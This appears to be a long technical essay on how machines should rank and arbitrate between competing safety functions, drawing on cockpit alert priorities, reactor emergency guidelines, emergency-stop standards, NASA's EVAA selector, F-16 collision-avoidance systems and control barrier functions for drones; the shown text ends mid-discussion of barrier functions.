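The table that determines which voice alert the crew hears when only one can play ranks TCAS II instructions to climb or descend only twentieth, below altitude callouts and "bank angle", although pilots must start to respond to them within 5 seconds. This order would make little sense as a ranking of dangers, but it can work for voice alerts because an altitude callout is over quickly. A designer who borrows an order from another field should therefore check whether it ranks messages or manoeuvres.

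European guidance differs in some details. *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* (2013), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets an order of 23 places but gives traffic alerts no number. It also ranks two take-off callouts above the warning of terrain ahead. One announces an engine failure, and the other announces V1, the speed above which the crew should continue the take-off. Both regulators put wind shear first and the most urgent terrain warnings next, so this part of the order seems well founded. The lower places depend more on judgement.

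### Six reactor functions and four colours

In a pressurised-water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Westinghouse and the owners of its reactors wrote emergency guidelines that rank six critical safety functions. The reasons in the table simplify the physics.

| Rank | Function | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
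| 1 | Subcriticality: keep the chain reaction shut down | A running reactor can produce more heat than the emergency systems can remove |
| 2 | Core cooling: keep water carrying heat away from the fuel | Radioactive decay heats the fuel even after shutdown |
| 3 | Heat sink: pass heat out through the steam generators | Cooling water needs somewhere to release its heat |
| 4 | Integrity: avoid cooling the pressure vessel too fast under pressure | A cracked vessel could lose its water |
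| 5 | Containment: keep radioactive material inside the building | The building is the last barrier if the others fail |
| 6 | Inventory: keep the right amount of water in the cooling circuit | A dangerous shortage will already show up under core cooling |

Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings that ends in a colour. Red means an extreme threat that needs immediate action, and orange means a severe threat that needs prompt action. Yellow means a condition is abnormal and the operators may decide whether to act. Green means the function is satisfied. For example, if the water leaving the core is hotter than about 650°C, the core-cooling tree ends in red.

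The operators go through the trees in rank order. If they find red, they stop their current procedure and start the one that restores that function. If they find orange, they check the remaining trees for red before starting work on the highest-ranked orange function. Once they start a restoration procedure, they complete it unless a higher-priority condition appears, which is a form of latching.

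Colour takes precedence over rank, so a red containment tree comes before an orange subcriticality tree, even though containment ranks four places lower. If both are red, subcriticality comes first. This prevents a moderate problem with a high-ranked function from delaying work on an extreme problem with a lower-ranked one. The drone's designer could use the same method by giving each safety function two or three levels of urgency and applying the fixed ranking only within a level. The method requires reliable thresholds between the levels, and operators or software that can check all the functions quickly.

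### Emergency stops that override almost everything

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. The standard and related rules qualify this fixed priority in several ways.

An emergency stop must not disable equipment for releasing trapped people. If a worker's hand is caught between two rollers, cutting all power may leave the rollers clamped on it, so the machine needs a way to separate them. The EU's Machinery Directive also requires the stop to avoid creating additional risks, and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. Cutting power to a crane's magnet, for example, could drop its load on someone.

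IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut power immediately or to brake the machine under power and then cut it. A heavy saw blade may stop sooner if the motor brakes it than if it coasts, so cutting power immediately could expose the worker to the moving blade for longer. ISO 13850 also lets a designer limit an emergency stop to a defined part of a plant. The button then has priority within that part, and machines elsewhere keep running.

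Emergency stops can rank so high because most factory machines are safer when they stand still. A drone falls when its motors stop, so a designer who gives flight termination the same rank should also apply the main qualification on emergency stops, that stopping must not create a new danger.

### When the highest-ranked alarm is false

A false alarm from a high-ranked function can block the response to a real danger handled by a lower-ranked one. The collision-avoidance system TCAS II occasionally treats its own aircraft's transponder reply as another aircraft at the same height and position. The FAA notes that crews may obey the resulting instruction because they don't know it comes from a fault, and that they may not have time to check whether a threat is real. The system therefore has to cross-check the alarm before giving the function priority.

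The 737 MAX crash off Indonesia in October 2018, which killed all 189 people aboard, shows how dangerous a missing cross-check can be. Indonesian investigators found that a miscalibrated sensor falsely indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS, a flight-control function, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to climb. MCAS had no formal place in the priority order for cockpit warnings, but in practice its response to the false reading took priority over keeping the aircraft clear of the water.

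A designer can estimate how reliable a high-ranked trigger needs to be. Suppose function A prevents two deaths when its trigger is real and function B prevents one, and the machine can act on only one of them. Giving A priority reduces the expected number of deaths only if

(probability that A's trigger is real) × 2 > (probability that B's trigger is real) × 1.

When 90% of B's triggers are real, ranking A first reduces expected deaths only if more than 45% of A's triggers are real. If A had as many nuisance activations as the air traffic controllers' conflict alert discussed earlier, at most 19% of its triggers would be real, and ranking it first would increase expected deaths even though A is meant to prevent greater harm.

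Improving A's trigger is usually better than lowering A's rank, which leaves people exposed when the hazard is real. For example, the system can require a second sensor to agree whenever another safety function is active. The sensors should not share a power supply or a source of error, or one fault may cause false readings from both. The designer can also limit what a false alarm can do. When the 737 MAX returned to service, MCAS compared two sensors, could act only once per event, and had less authority than the pilots had through the control column.

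The reactor guidelines include a check for intentional conditions. Low water flow to the steam generators can turn the heat-sink tree red, but the operators may have reduced that flow on purpose. The restoration procedure includes an instruction not to continue if they did.

### Rules that form a cycle

Pairwise rules can be sensible separately and still produce no overall order. Consider three rules for the drone.

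- Aircraft avoidance prevails over the geofence, because a collision would be more severe than crossing the boundary.
- The geofence prevails over flight termination, because a turn is reversible and a fall is not.
- Flight termination prevails over aircraft avoidance, because people outside the permitted area have not accepted any risk from the drone.

If all three functions are active, each one loses to another, so an arbiter that compares them two at a time will give different results depending on which pair its code compares first. If it begins with aircraft avoidance and the geofence, avoidance wins and then loses to flight termination, so the motors stop and the drone falls. If it begins with the geofence and flight termination, the geofence wins and then loses to avoidance, so the drone keeps flying and turns outwards.

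An analyst can find cycles by drawing a graph with one dot for each function and an arrow from the function that prevails to the one that gives way. The analyst removes a dot that has no arrow pointing to it, along with its outgoing arrows, and repeats this until no such dot is left. If every dot has been removed, the order of removal is a valid priority order. If some remain, they contain a cycle. A short program can run this check every time someone changes a rule.

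Cycles become easy to create as functions are added. With six functions and a rule for each of the 15 pairs, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of rules. Only 6! = 720 of them, about 2%, correspond to a consistent order. Designers don't choose rules at random, so real sets should be consistent much more often. But when different teams settle different pairs, each may use a different criterion, as in the drone example, whose three rules rely on severity, reversibility and who bears the risk.

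The designer can break this cycle in two ways. One is to change the triggers so that flight termination activates only when the drone can no longer turn back in time, and the geofence switches off at that moment. These two functions then never conflict, and the order becomes flight termination, aircraft avoidance, geofence. The other is to reverse the third rule, which makes the order aircraft avoidance, geofence, flight termination. The first order drops a drone that might have avoided an aircraft, and the second may let it fly over people outside the area. Software can detect a cycle, but the designer has to choose which rule to change and record why.

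### One order for each phase

An order that works in one phase of operation may be wrong in another. Flight termination can safely rank near the top when the drone is hovering a metre above its launch pad, because cutting the motors there does little more than damage the drone. It should rank much lower when the drone is cruising over a road. Similarly, EASA's V1 callout matters during a take-off run but has no use in cruise.

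The remedy is to set a separate order for each phase. The FAA lets designers raise an alert's class in certain phases and asks them to state what information determines a change in priority. The drone might have one order for take-off and landing and another for cruise. The designer has to check each order separately for cycles, since a change that fixes a problem in one phase can create a cycle in another.

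Using a separate order for each phase depends on identifying the phase correctly. The switches on the Tupolev in Moscow, for example, did not register that it had landed. The designer therefore needs a default order for when sensors disagree about the phase. That order should give irreversible actions low priority unless there is strong evidence for them.

A phase can also change while a function is in control. If an aircraft descends below the height at which TCAS II stops giving instructions while one is active, the instruction ends without the usual "clear of conflict" message, even though the other aircraft may still be close. A drone designer can avoid a similar gap by keeping the active function in control until it releases control, and only then applying the new order. The exception is an action that the new phase makes dangerous, such as a descent that continues below the height of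 nearby buildings.

The reactor guidelines also make an exception when a plant loses all its alternating-current power. Operators continue to watch the status trees, but they concentrate on restoring power instead of following the restoration procedures, many of which depend on electric pumps. A priority order should state the conditions it depends on, so that operators know when to stop using it.

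### Who may rank harms to different people

Most of the cockpit priority order raises no question of fairness, because a stall and a collision with the ground threaten the same passengers. A drone's priority order, however, can move risk from one group to another. If avoiding other aircraft takes priority over containment, people on the ground face more risk so that people in an aircraft face less. People disagree about whether designers, regulators or the public should decide if that exchange is acceptable.

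In 2017, the German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules. Under these rules, protecting human life comes before protecting animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not choose between people based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the priority of human life and the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

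The best argument for leaving the ranking to designers is that they know what the machine can sense and do. A rule that protects children over adults, for example, would be useless as well as objectionable if the sensors couldn't reliably tell them apart. The commission itself held that genuine choices between one life and another depend too much on the situation to be standardised in advance. The objection is that designers work for companies that need to please their customers. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which participants favoured cars that protect their occupants whatever the consequences. A manufacturer that met this demand would protect its customers by putting pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase, at greater risk.

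Regulators can prevent this by applying the same limits to every manufacturer, and they answer to elected governments. This strongly supports rules such as the German ban on considering personal characteristics. But general rules leave many everyday decisions open, and following them strictly can make things worse. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, and showed them a car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line prohibited overtaking, no safe passing zone was visible, the opposite lane was momentarily empty, and the passenger had an important meeting.

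The specialists consistently put safety first, but were flexible about traffic law when the context seemed to justify it. They also gave some weight to efficiency. One pointed out that a car that accepted no risk might never move, and another that excessive caution could disrupt traffic. They disagreed about local customs: one wanted cars to uphold legal standards even where local driving habits were unsafe, while another wanted them to adapt to regional behaviour. From the interviews, the researchers identified 13 categories of reasons and linked them to groups such as lawmakers, designers, passengers and other road users.

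This work makes a good case that a simple order of safety, law and convenience is too crude for ordinary driving. It is weaker evidence about who should choose a better one, because the researchers attributed reasons to lawmakers and the public but interviewed neither group as such. A regulator could also argue that flexibility needs limits, because a manufacturer's software makes the same exception in every car. If the software allows crossing a double line, a fleet may take the risk that a single driver takes once thousands of times a day.

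The argument for asking the public is that they will bear the risk. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare in a fatal crash. Its results don't supply a single order of priority because, as Suryana and colleagues note, they varied considerably between cultures. Participants also tended to spare the young over the old, which the German rules forbid. A majority preference may still be unfair to the people it disadvantages. Critics add that such stark choices are rare in real driving. Surveys about small everyday risks, such as how closely a car may pass a cyclist, would be more useful to designers.

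Lawmakers could reasonably set the limits after public debate, with regulators approving each priority order and its reasons, and designers ranking the functions within those limits. The German commission supported part of this when it called for publicly available guidelines and independent review. But its rules would not settle the drone's conflict, because the people in the aircraft and the people on the ground are all uninvolved in the drone's flight, and the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people applies to both groups. The operator can't get consent from everyone below, but can tell the regulator which group the priority order exposes to more risk, and by how much.

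## Choosing between safety functions while the system runs

An arbiter that ranks the active safety functions while the machine is running can account for conditions that a fixed order can't, such as how close another aircraft is or how many people are below the drone. NASA and the US Air Force have both tested such arbiters, which they built on run-time assurance. Run-time assurance is simplest when the machine faces only one danger.

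### One danger at a time

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, saved him. Its monitor compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain and predicts where an escape manoeuvre would take the aircraft, allowing for errors in the prediction. When it is almost too late to avoid the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then hands control back.

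A student's F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student three times to recover, and Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The prediction is necessary because a machine can be within a safety limit now and still be certain to break it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limit, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a particular controller can keep the machine within the limit. Better brakes would enlarge the car's safe set. A monitor's threshold is therefore valid only for the recovery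 action it was designed around, and only if that action starts on time.

### Why simultaneous triggers burden the switch

A run-time assurance system can have one monitor and several recovery actions, so the monitor has to choose an action that suits the danger. It can also have several monitors that share one action. In the drone that Ancel and colleagues tested, loss of satellite navigation and a battery with less than 200 seconds of flight left both led to an immediate landing, so it made no difference which monitor took priority. Systems with several monitors and different recovery actions are the hardest to verify.

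Suppose a drone is flying towards its boundary at 20 metres per second. It is 30 metres away and needs 25 metres to turn back, so the geofence can still keep it inside. But if aircraft avoidance controls the drone for the next second and keeps it on the same course, only 10 metres will remain and the drone will cross the boundary. Engineers may have proved that each function works from this starting point, but each proof assumed that the function would have control when it needed it.

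To supply the missing evidence, an engineer has to show which function the switch selects for every combination of triggered functions, how long the others wait, and whether they can still succeed after waiting. If the order in which functions trigger also matters, as it does when the first one latches, the delivery drone's 57 combinations become 1,950 sequences.

ASTM's standard requires a single source of control but doesn't prescribe how to choose it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the designer must provide clear priority logic and may place it in the monitor or the switch. They ask researchers to study arbitration in more detail.

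### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is a detailed attempt at such logic. It has a separate monitor for each danger, including terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, explained in Aviation Week's podcast interview *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that one monitor covering every danger would become complex and could be as difficult to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to keep safe.

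EVAA settles conflicts between its monitors in four steps.

1. Each monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross its safety limit and selects a manoeuvre that would prevent it.
2. The monitor calculates the consequence of not getting control, using a set of rules of behaviour.
3. A selector called the Moral Compass compares the consequence values and gives control to the monitor with the highest one.
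4. A command coupler translates the chosen manoeuvre into instructions for the particular autopilot on board.

When the danger has passed, control returns to the software or pilot flying the mission.

The Moral Compass takes its moral judgements from the rules of behaviour, which put human safety above property and property above the mission, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. On an unpiloted aircraft, these rules can allow the aircraft to be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted one. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* therefore labels a mid-air collision as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. Because nobody is aboard the drone, avoiding traffic comes before avoiding terrain, the reverse of the usual cockpit order. This is reasonable over empty land but could be wrong over a crowd, so the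 terrain monitor needs data on whether people are below.

The architecture leaves the weights to be supplied by a regulator, or whoever has authority over the area, Skoog expects. The aircraft could use different rules over a desert and over a city. Setting the weights separately makes the value judgement visible and lets someone change it without redesigning the monitors. The designer still needs a rule for ties, since two monitors can both predict loss of life. One option is to respond first to the danger with less time left, if there is time to deal with both.

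Separate monitors also have a weakness, because a terrain monitor that ignores traffic might choose a left turn towards another aircraft when a right turn would avoid both dangers. NASA flew the first version without integration between monitors to see how they would interact. Skoog's diagram of the second version includes a list of non-viable manoeuvres, ordered by consequence, which suggests that the selector could rule out an escape that creates another danger. A controller that computes one action within all the limits would address the problem more fully, but would be harder to check.

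The second version also has an integrity manager. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, say it checks the health of the system's own components, the consistency of changing data, and the behaviour of the wider control loop. They also add a second switch, meant to keep the safety monitors working in emergencies when the system's integrity has degraded. After an engine failure, for example, a forced-landing function could steer towards a field, and the aircraft-avoidance monitor could still interrupt it.

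### Simulators, a small drone and two helicopters

NASA used the first version of EVAA in the 2017 flight tests, which included a tall obstacle and a no-fly zone. Control of the small drone passed between the route-following software, the geofence and ground collision avoidance. Skoog lists resolving conflicts between monitors as an accomplishment, but gives no number of runs or failure rate. The flights therefore show that the selector can work in the air, but not how reliably it does so.

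NASA planned to introduce the second version in four stages. In the first, EVAA would only read the sensors. In the second, it would fly avoidance manoeuvres when an operator threw a switch. It would avoid terrain and aircraft automatically in the third stage and use the remaining monitors in the fourth. The team was preparing to fly the second stage when California's stay-at-home order stopped flight testing in 2020. Engineers continued working from home, with the flight hardware connected to a commercial flight simulator.

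NASA reports that in simulator tests, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. In rural and wilderness areas, the forced-landing function matched or exceeded the safety of human pilots flying within sight of the aircraft. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) adds that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards. But because a simulator supplies the sensor signals, these results provide little evidence of how the selector would handle errors that the engineers hadn't thought to simulate.

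EVAA later flew on two crewed Sikorsky helicopters under the name "middleware". *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes the campaign, which ran from March 2022 to October 2023 and included staged conflicts between the two aircraft. These flights tested the software on full-size aircraft with real motion and traffic.

The flight tests probably examined the Moral Compass's central idea less thoroughly. *Integration of Automated Systems (IAS) Flight Test Overview* (Baccheschi and Rorie, 2023) describes a plan in which all the algorithms would run together, but the middleware would choose one output according to the phase of flight. The tests would use simulated terrain for ground avoidance and virtual aircraft for encounters with several threats. In eight of the ten basic encounters for each configuration, the helicopter would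 follow the collision-avoidance instruction automatically, and the pilot could disengage the automatic response. A flight under this plan could succeed without the software comparing the consequences of hitting real terrain with those of hitting a real aircraft.

### Avoiding aircraft and terrain in an F-16

Fighter pilots train by flying close to one another, so an avoidance system that acts early would ruin the exercise. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) sets three requirements, in order of priority, for the automatic air collision avoidance system (Auto ACAS).

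1. Do no harm: the system must not damage the aircraft.
2. Do not interfere: it must not get in the way of the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Turner and colleagues defend putting collision prevention last by arguing that partial protection is better than complete protection that pilots reject. Training rules usually keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart, so Auto ACAS waits until even its own aggressive manoeuvre would leave a gap of less than 500 feet. It has to act before that gap becomes too small to allow for the size of the aircraft and errors in the data.

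The system scores nearby aircraft by their distance and closing speed, then keeps the three with the highest scores. If an aircraft is moving away, its speed doesn't affect its score. This ranks threats at run time, but only threats of one kind, so the arbiter doesn't have to compare a collision with another type of harm.

The system has nine avoidance manoeuvres. Seven combine a 5g pull with a change in bank angle between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right. In another, the aircraft pushes its nose down, and in the last, it continues what the pilot was doing. The system considers three at a time and uses the rules of the air to discard unsuitable manoeuvres. For example, if two fighters approach each other nearly head-on, it removes left turns so that both turn right.

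Each aircraft predicts its path for the next 4.5 seconds and shares the prediction over a data link. Four aircraft with three candidate manoeuvres each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and each aircraft looks for the combination with the best predicted separation. The software draws a cone around every chosen path to allow for uncertainty. When two cones touch, the aircraft manoeuvre, usually for 2 to 3 seconds. The pilots regain control once the aircraft are separating sufficiently, or after 4.5 seconds at the latest.

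If the cones already overlap, the system doesn't manoeuvre. Turner and colleagues included this check because each aircraft chooses its own manoeuvre, and two badly matched choices could cause a collision. The system also stands by during close formation flight. Like the requirements, both rules put avoiding harmful interventions ahead of preventing every collision.

The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines Auto GCAS, which monitors terrain, with Auto ACAS, which tracks other aircraft. Both connect to the flight controls. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) doesn't explain publicly which manoeuvre prevails if the best way to avoid another aircraft is to fly towards the ground, so other designers can learn little from Auto ICAS about the hardest part of the integration.

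The Air Force's test pilot school first evaluated the combined system in 2015, and further tests began at Edwards Air Force Base in 2016, according to an Aviation Week article reposted by Grams luftfartsblogg (2017). AFRL says the 2017 flight tests showed that the system was suitable for operational use. But the data link used in testing wasn't suitable for service, and the aircraft lacked a replacement with enough speed and encryption. AFRL was also developing a version for the F-35 with the United Kingdom. It planned flight tests for summer 2022 and expected the same data link problem.

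Weber's AFRL article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) still presented the air and integrated systems as technology the team had developed. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that either has entered service. Auto GCAS remains in use, and technicians were maintaining its components at a base in New Mexico in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). By July 2020, it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to AFRL. Those rescues are strong evidence for automatic recovery from a single danger, but they don't test how a system arbitrates when dangers conflict.

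### Severity or expected harm

A false alarm can make an arbiter that ranks dangers by severity alone choose the wrong action, as it can with a fixed priority order. Suppose an air taxi with four people aboard receives a terrain alert that requires a climb and a traffic alert that requires a descent. Suppose also that the traffic is a small drone and that hitting it would kill one person on average.

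| | Terrain alert | Traffic alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the danger is real and the aircraft doesn't respond | 4 | 1 |
| Probability that the danger is real | 1% | 50% |
| Expected deaths if the aircraft doesn't respond | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Ranking by severity makes the air taxi climb, since four deaths are worse than one, but ranking by probability times severity makes it descend. Over 1,000 encounters like this, always climbing would lead to about 500 deaths in collisions with drones, and always descending to about 40 deaths in collisions with terrain. This assumes that each manoeuvre prevents the danger it is meant for and doesn't make the other more likely.

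The advantage of comparing expected harm depends on how accurate the estimates are. In this example, climbing becomes the better choice when the terrain alert has more than a 12.5% chance of being real, because 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. The 1% might be an average over many flights, mostly over flat land. In a foggy mountain valley, the true probability might be 20%. Descending would then lead to 0.8 expected deaths and climbing to 0.5, so an arbiter that still used the average would wrongly choose to descend.

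A small error can also change the ranking if the two expected harms are close, but the wrong choice then adds little expected harm. Large errors matter more, and they are most likely for rare dangers because engineers have few cases to learn from. If they have recorded 100 terrain alerts and only one was real, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that an alert is real runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With four people aboard, the decision is the same across this whole range. With 20 aboard, the ranking would change at 2.5%, so engineers couldn't tell from these data which alert should come first.

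Choosing the highest of several estimates also favours functions that overestimate. Suppose a real danger has an expected harm of 0.5 deaths, and the arbiter estimates it correctly. Three lesser dangers are active with expected harms of 0.1 deaths each, and each of their monitors has an independent 10% chance of overestimating by a factor of ten. The chance that at least one of them reads 1.0 and takes control is then 27% (1 − 0.9³). Adding monitors increases this chance, even if each new monitor is as accurate as the old ones. A designer can reduce the problem by checking estimates against recorded outcomes and limiting how quickly they can rise without support from a second sensor.

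Ancel and colleagues used a coarser method for one danger, loss of control. Their drone estimated where it would fall and how likely it was to kill or injure someone there, based on population density, shelter, the area of impact and the drone's energy. It then sorted severity and likelihood into four bands each and used a table of these bands to choose between no action, flying to an assigned landing point, and landing immediately.

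The "probable" band covers likelihoods from 0.1 to 0.5, so mistaking 0.2 for 0.4 changes nothing, but mistaking 0.09 for 0.11 moves the drone into a different band and may change its action. The flights barely tested the likelihood half of the table. The engineers didn't impair the motors or autopilot, and they set a constant high wind that kept the likelihood at "probable" or above. Any change in the recommended action therefore came from population density. Most of the other monitors treated their alerts as certain.

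It is unclear how far EVAA's consequence values include probability. Skoog defines consequence as what will happen if a monitor doesn't get control, while NASA describes the Moral Compass as weighing the odds of safety. This matters less if monitors trigger at the last moment, as Auto GCAS does, because most alerts should be real and severity is a reasonable guide. If monitors trigger early to leave more escape routes, false alarms become more common, and the arbiter needs probabilities as well as severity.

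Comparing expected harm is the better method when the estimates have a sound basis and the difference between the options is large. Otherwise a fixed order is safer, because an assessor can see in advance what the machine will do. Manufacturers may also hesitate to use expected harm, since an investigator could find that passengers died after software overrode a correct terrain warning. That objection is politically persuasive, but accepting it in the air-taxi example would cause many more deaths than it prevented.

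### Switching back and forth

Ranking safety functions at run time can make a machine switch rapidly between them. Suppose a drone is between an approaching aircraft and the boundary of its own flight area, with an expected harm of 0.50 from the aircraft and 0.48 from crossing the boundary. If the arbiter updates these estimates ten times a second and each fluctuates by 0.05, it may reverse the drone's turn several times a second. The drone needs about a second to bank from one side to the other, so it flies almost straight and avoids neither danger.

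When the drone turns away from the aircraft, it gets closer to the boundary and the expected harm from crossing it rises, so the arbiter selects the geofence. The drone then turns inwards, which raises the risk from the aircraft. Better sensors won't always solve this, because each decision can be correct when the arbiter makes it and the drone can still end up with no useful manoeuvre.

Three methods keep a function in control long enough to work.

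| Method | Illustrative rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latching | Aircraft avoidance keeps control until the other aircraft is moving away | The drone may continue a manoeuvre after another danger has become worse |
| Hysteresis | Another function takes over only if its expected harm is at least 20% higher | The drone may accept up to 20% more expected harm |
| Minimum hold time | A function keeps control for at least 2 seconds | At 20 metres per second, the drone flies 40 metres before it can respond to another danger |

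*Hysteresis* means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. Auto ACAS uses it to decide whether two fighters are in formation. Once they are, the software adds 20% to the limits on distance and closing speed in the innermost zone, so small movements don't switch the protection on and off. Manoeuvre selection works the same way, with the current choice ranked first until another is clearly better.

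Auto ACAS also reviews its choice of manoeuvre only at intervals. Messages between aircraft take time and are sometimes lost, so if each aircraft chose again in every processing cycle, its decisions could become inconsistent with the others'. Between reviews, the software updates the predicted paths but doesn't change the manoeuvres, so a better escape may have to wait for the next review.

The designer should base the hold time, during which the system keeps to its chosen safety function, on the machine's dynamics. If a drone needs one second to bank and another to move clear, a half-second hold stops the software from switching during that time but ends before the drone can complete a useful turn. A five-second hold would let the drone finish the turn, but it would fly 100 metres before it could respond to a new danger. A sensible compromise is to keep the hold when a new danger has similar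 expected harm and let a much greater one interrupt it. The designer then has to test the interruption separately, because a false alarm with a high enough expected harm can also end the hold.

Release also needs testing. In the NASA flights over virtual buildings and crowds, the pilot took control after each automatic response, steered past the hazard and restarted the route. Returning to the route also required the pilot's permission through the throttle setting. This was cautious, but the flights therefore didn't show whether the drone could decide by itself when to resume its mission without triggering the same function again.

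Oscillations can also come from sources other than the arbiter. Baccheschi and colleagues recorded automation-induced oscillations while a helicopter was setting up a flight-path manoeuvre. An engineer who sees a machine weaving should check whether the arbiter switched control. If it didn't, latching won't help, and the fault may lie in the controller that flies the manoeuvre.

### When the arbiter fails

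A failed arbiter can disable every safety function at once. Suppose each of six functions fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, all six would fail together about once in 10¹⁸ demands. Real functions fail together far more often than that because they share sensors and power supplies. But if all their commands pass through an arbiter that also fails once in 1,000 demands, the machine loses all six at that rate, so the arbiter limits how reliable the whole set can be.

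Nagarajan and colleagues say that run-time assurance components need the same level of assurance that the function they supervise would require. A switch that protects against a fatal failure needs equally strong evidence even if its code is short, though short code makes that evidence easier to obtain. For example, the Moral Compass only has to find the highest of several values, so engineers can test that step exhaustively.

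The selector depends on monitors sending correct consequence values. A faulty monitor that always sends "loss of life" would take control and keep it, even if the selector worked perfectly. EVAA's planned integrity checks include cross-checks of boundaries and checks on how long a monitor's output persists, which could reveal such a fault. Faults are harder to detect when several monitors share the same software. Skoog said in 2021 that EVAA's latest version used the same collision-avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace. Sharing code saves work and leaves less to verify, but a single error could corrupt several consequence values in the same way, so comparing them might not reveal it.

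A separate component can check the arbiter's output. On Ancel and colleagues' drone, an autopilot monitor allowed an immediate landing from any state but allowed a hover only when position and speed data were healthy. Flying to an assigned landing point also required valid coordinates. The arbiter never sent an invalid command in flight, so the engineers tested the monitor's ability to reject commands in the laboratory. The check can stop an impossible command, but it can't detect a poor choice between possible ones, such as landing when hovering would be better.

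The drone also had radio-controlled relays that could cut power to the research computers and disconnect them from the autopilot. The crew could use these to disable a faulty arbiter, but they would also lose the protections that depended on it. A second arbiter running the same code might make the same mistake as the first. If the two ran different code, something would have to decide between them when they disagreed.

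The designer therefore needs a simple response for the autopilot to carry out when the arbiter stops sending valid commands. The response has to start quickly, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 200 metres if it waited 10 seconds before treating a missing signal as a failure. Auto ACAS can do nothing when a solution is doubtful because a pilot is still flying the aircraft, but a drone with no link to its operator would then stay on the course that triggered the safety functions.

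## Computing one action that respects several safety limits

A controller can treat each safety function as a limit on the machine's commands and look for one command that satisfies every limit. If a drone can stay clear of an aircraft and inside its geofence by turning 30 degrees left, nobody has to decide which function matters more. Unlike the switching architectures in the previous section, which give control to one function and block the others until it releases control, this method needs a priority order only when no command satisfies every limit.

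### A limit that tightens near the boundary

Engineers often write these limits as *control barrier functions*. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a geofence, h can be the distance to the boundary. The machine may then use only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. In plain words, the machine may approach the limit, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. With α(h) = 0.2h, a drone 50 metres from its boundary may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and a drone 10 metres away at up to 2 m/s. At the boundary it may not approach at all. The function h counts as a control barrier function only if at least one available command satisfies the condition in every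 safe state.

This example assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. Its motors actually control acceleration, so engineers apply the same idea twice:

d²h/dt² + (λ₁ + λ₂) dh/dt + λ₁λ₂h ≥ 0.

With both constants at 1 per second, a drone that is 30 metres from its boundary and approaching at 20 m/s must accelerate away from it at 10 m/s² or more (2 × 20 − 30). If the motors can provide only 4 m/s², no available action satisfies even this one limit.

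The pilot or normal controller still proposes a command, u₀. A safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to dhᵢ/dt ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ) for every limit i,

with u restricted to what the actuators can deliver. If the proposed command is within all the limits, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest command that is.

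*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* applies this method to a simulated aircraft flying at about 160 m/s. The first version avoided another aircraft but failed at a geofence. Its barrier function used position and velocity but not bank angle, and an aircraft has to bank to turn. The filter therefore commanded the aircraft to slow to a stop in front of the fence, which satisfied the equations but is impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft.

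A second version included the rate of turn. In a simulation with another aircraft and two geofence boundaries, the controlled aircraft accelerated, pitched up and turned left to avoid the other one. It then turned right to stay inside the boundaries and flew on parallel to the fence. The filter merged the three limits into one by using a smooth version of the smallest h:

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + e^(−κh₃)).

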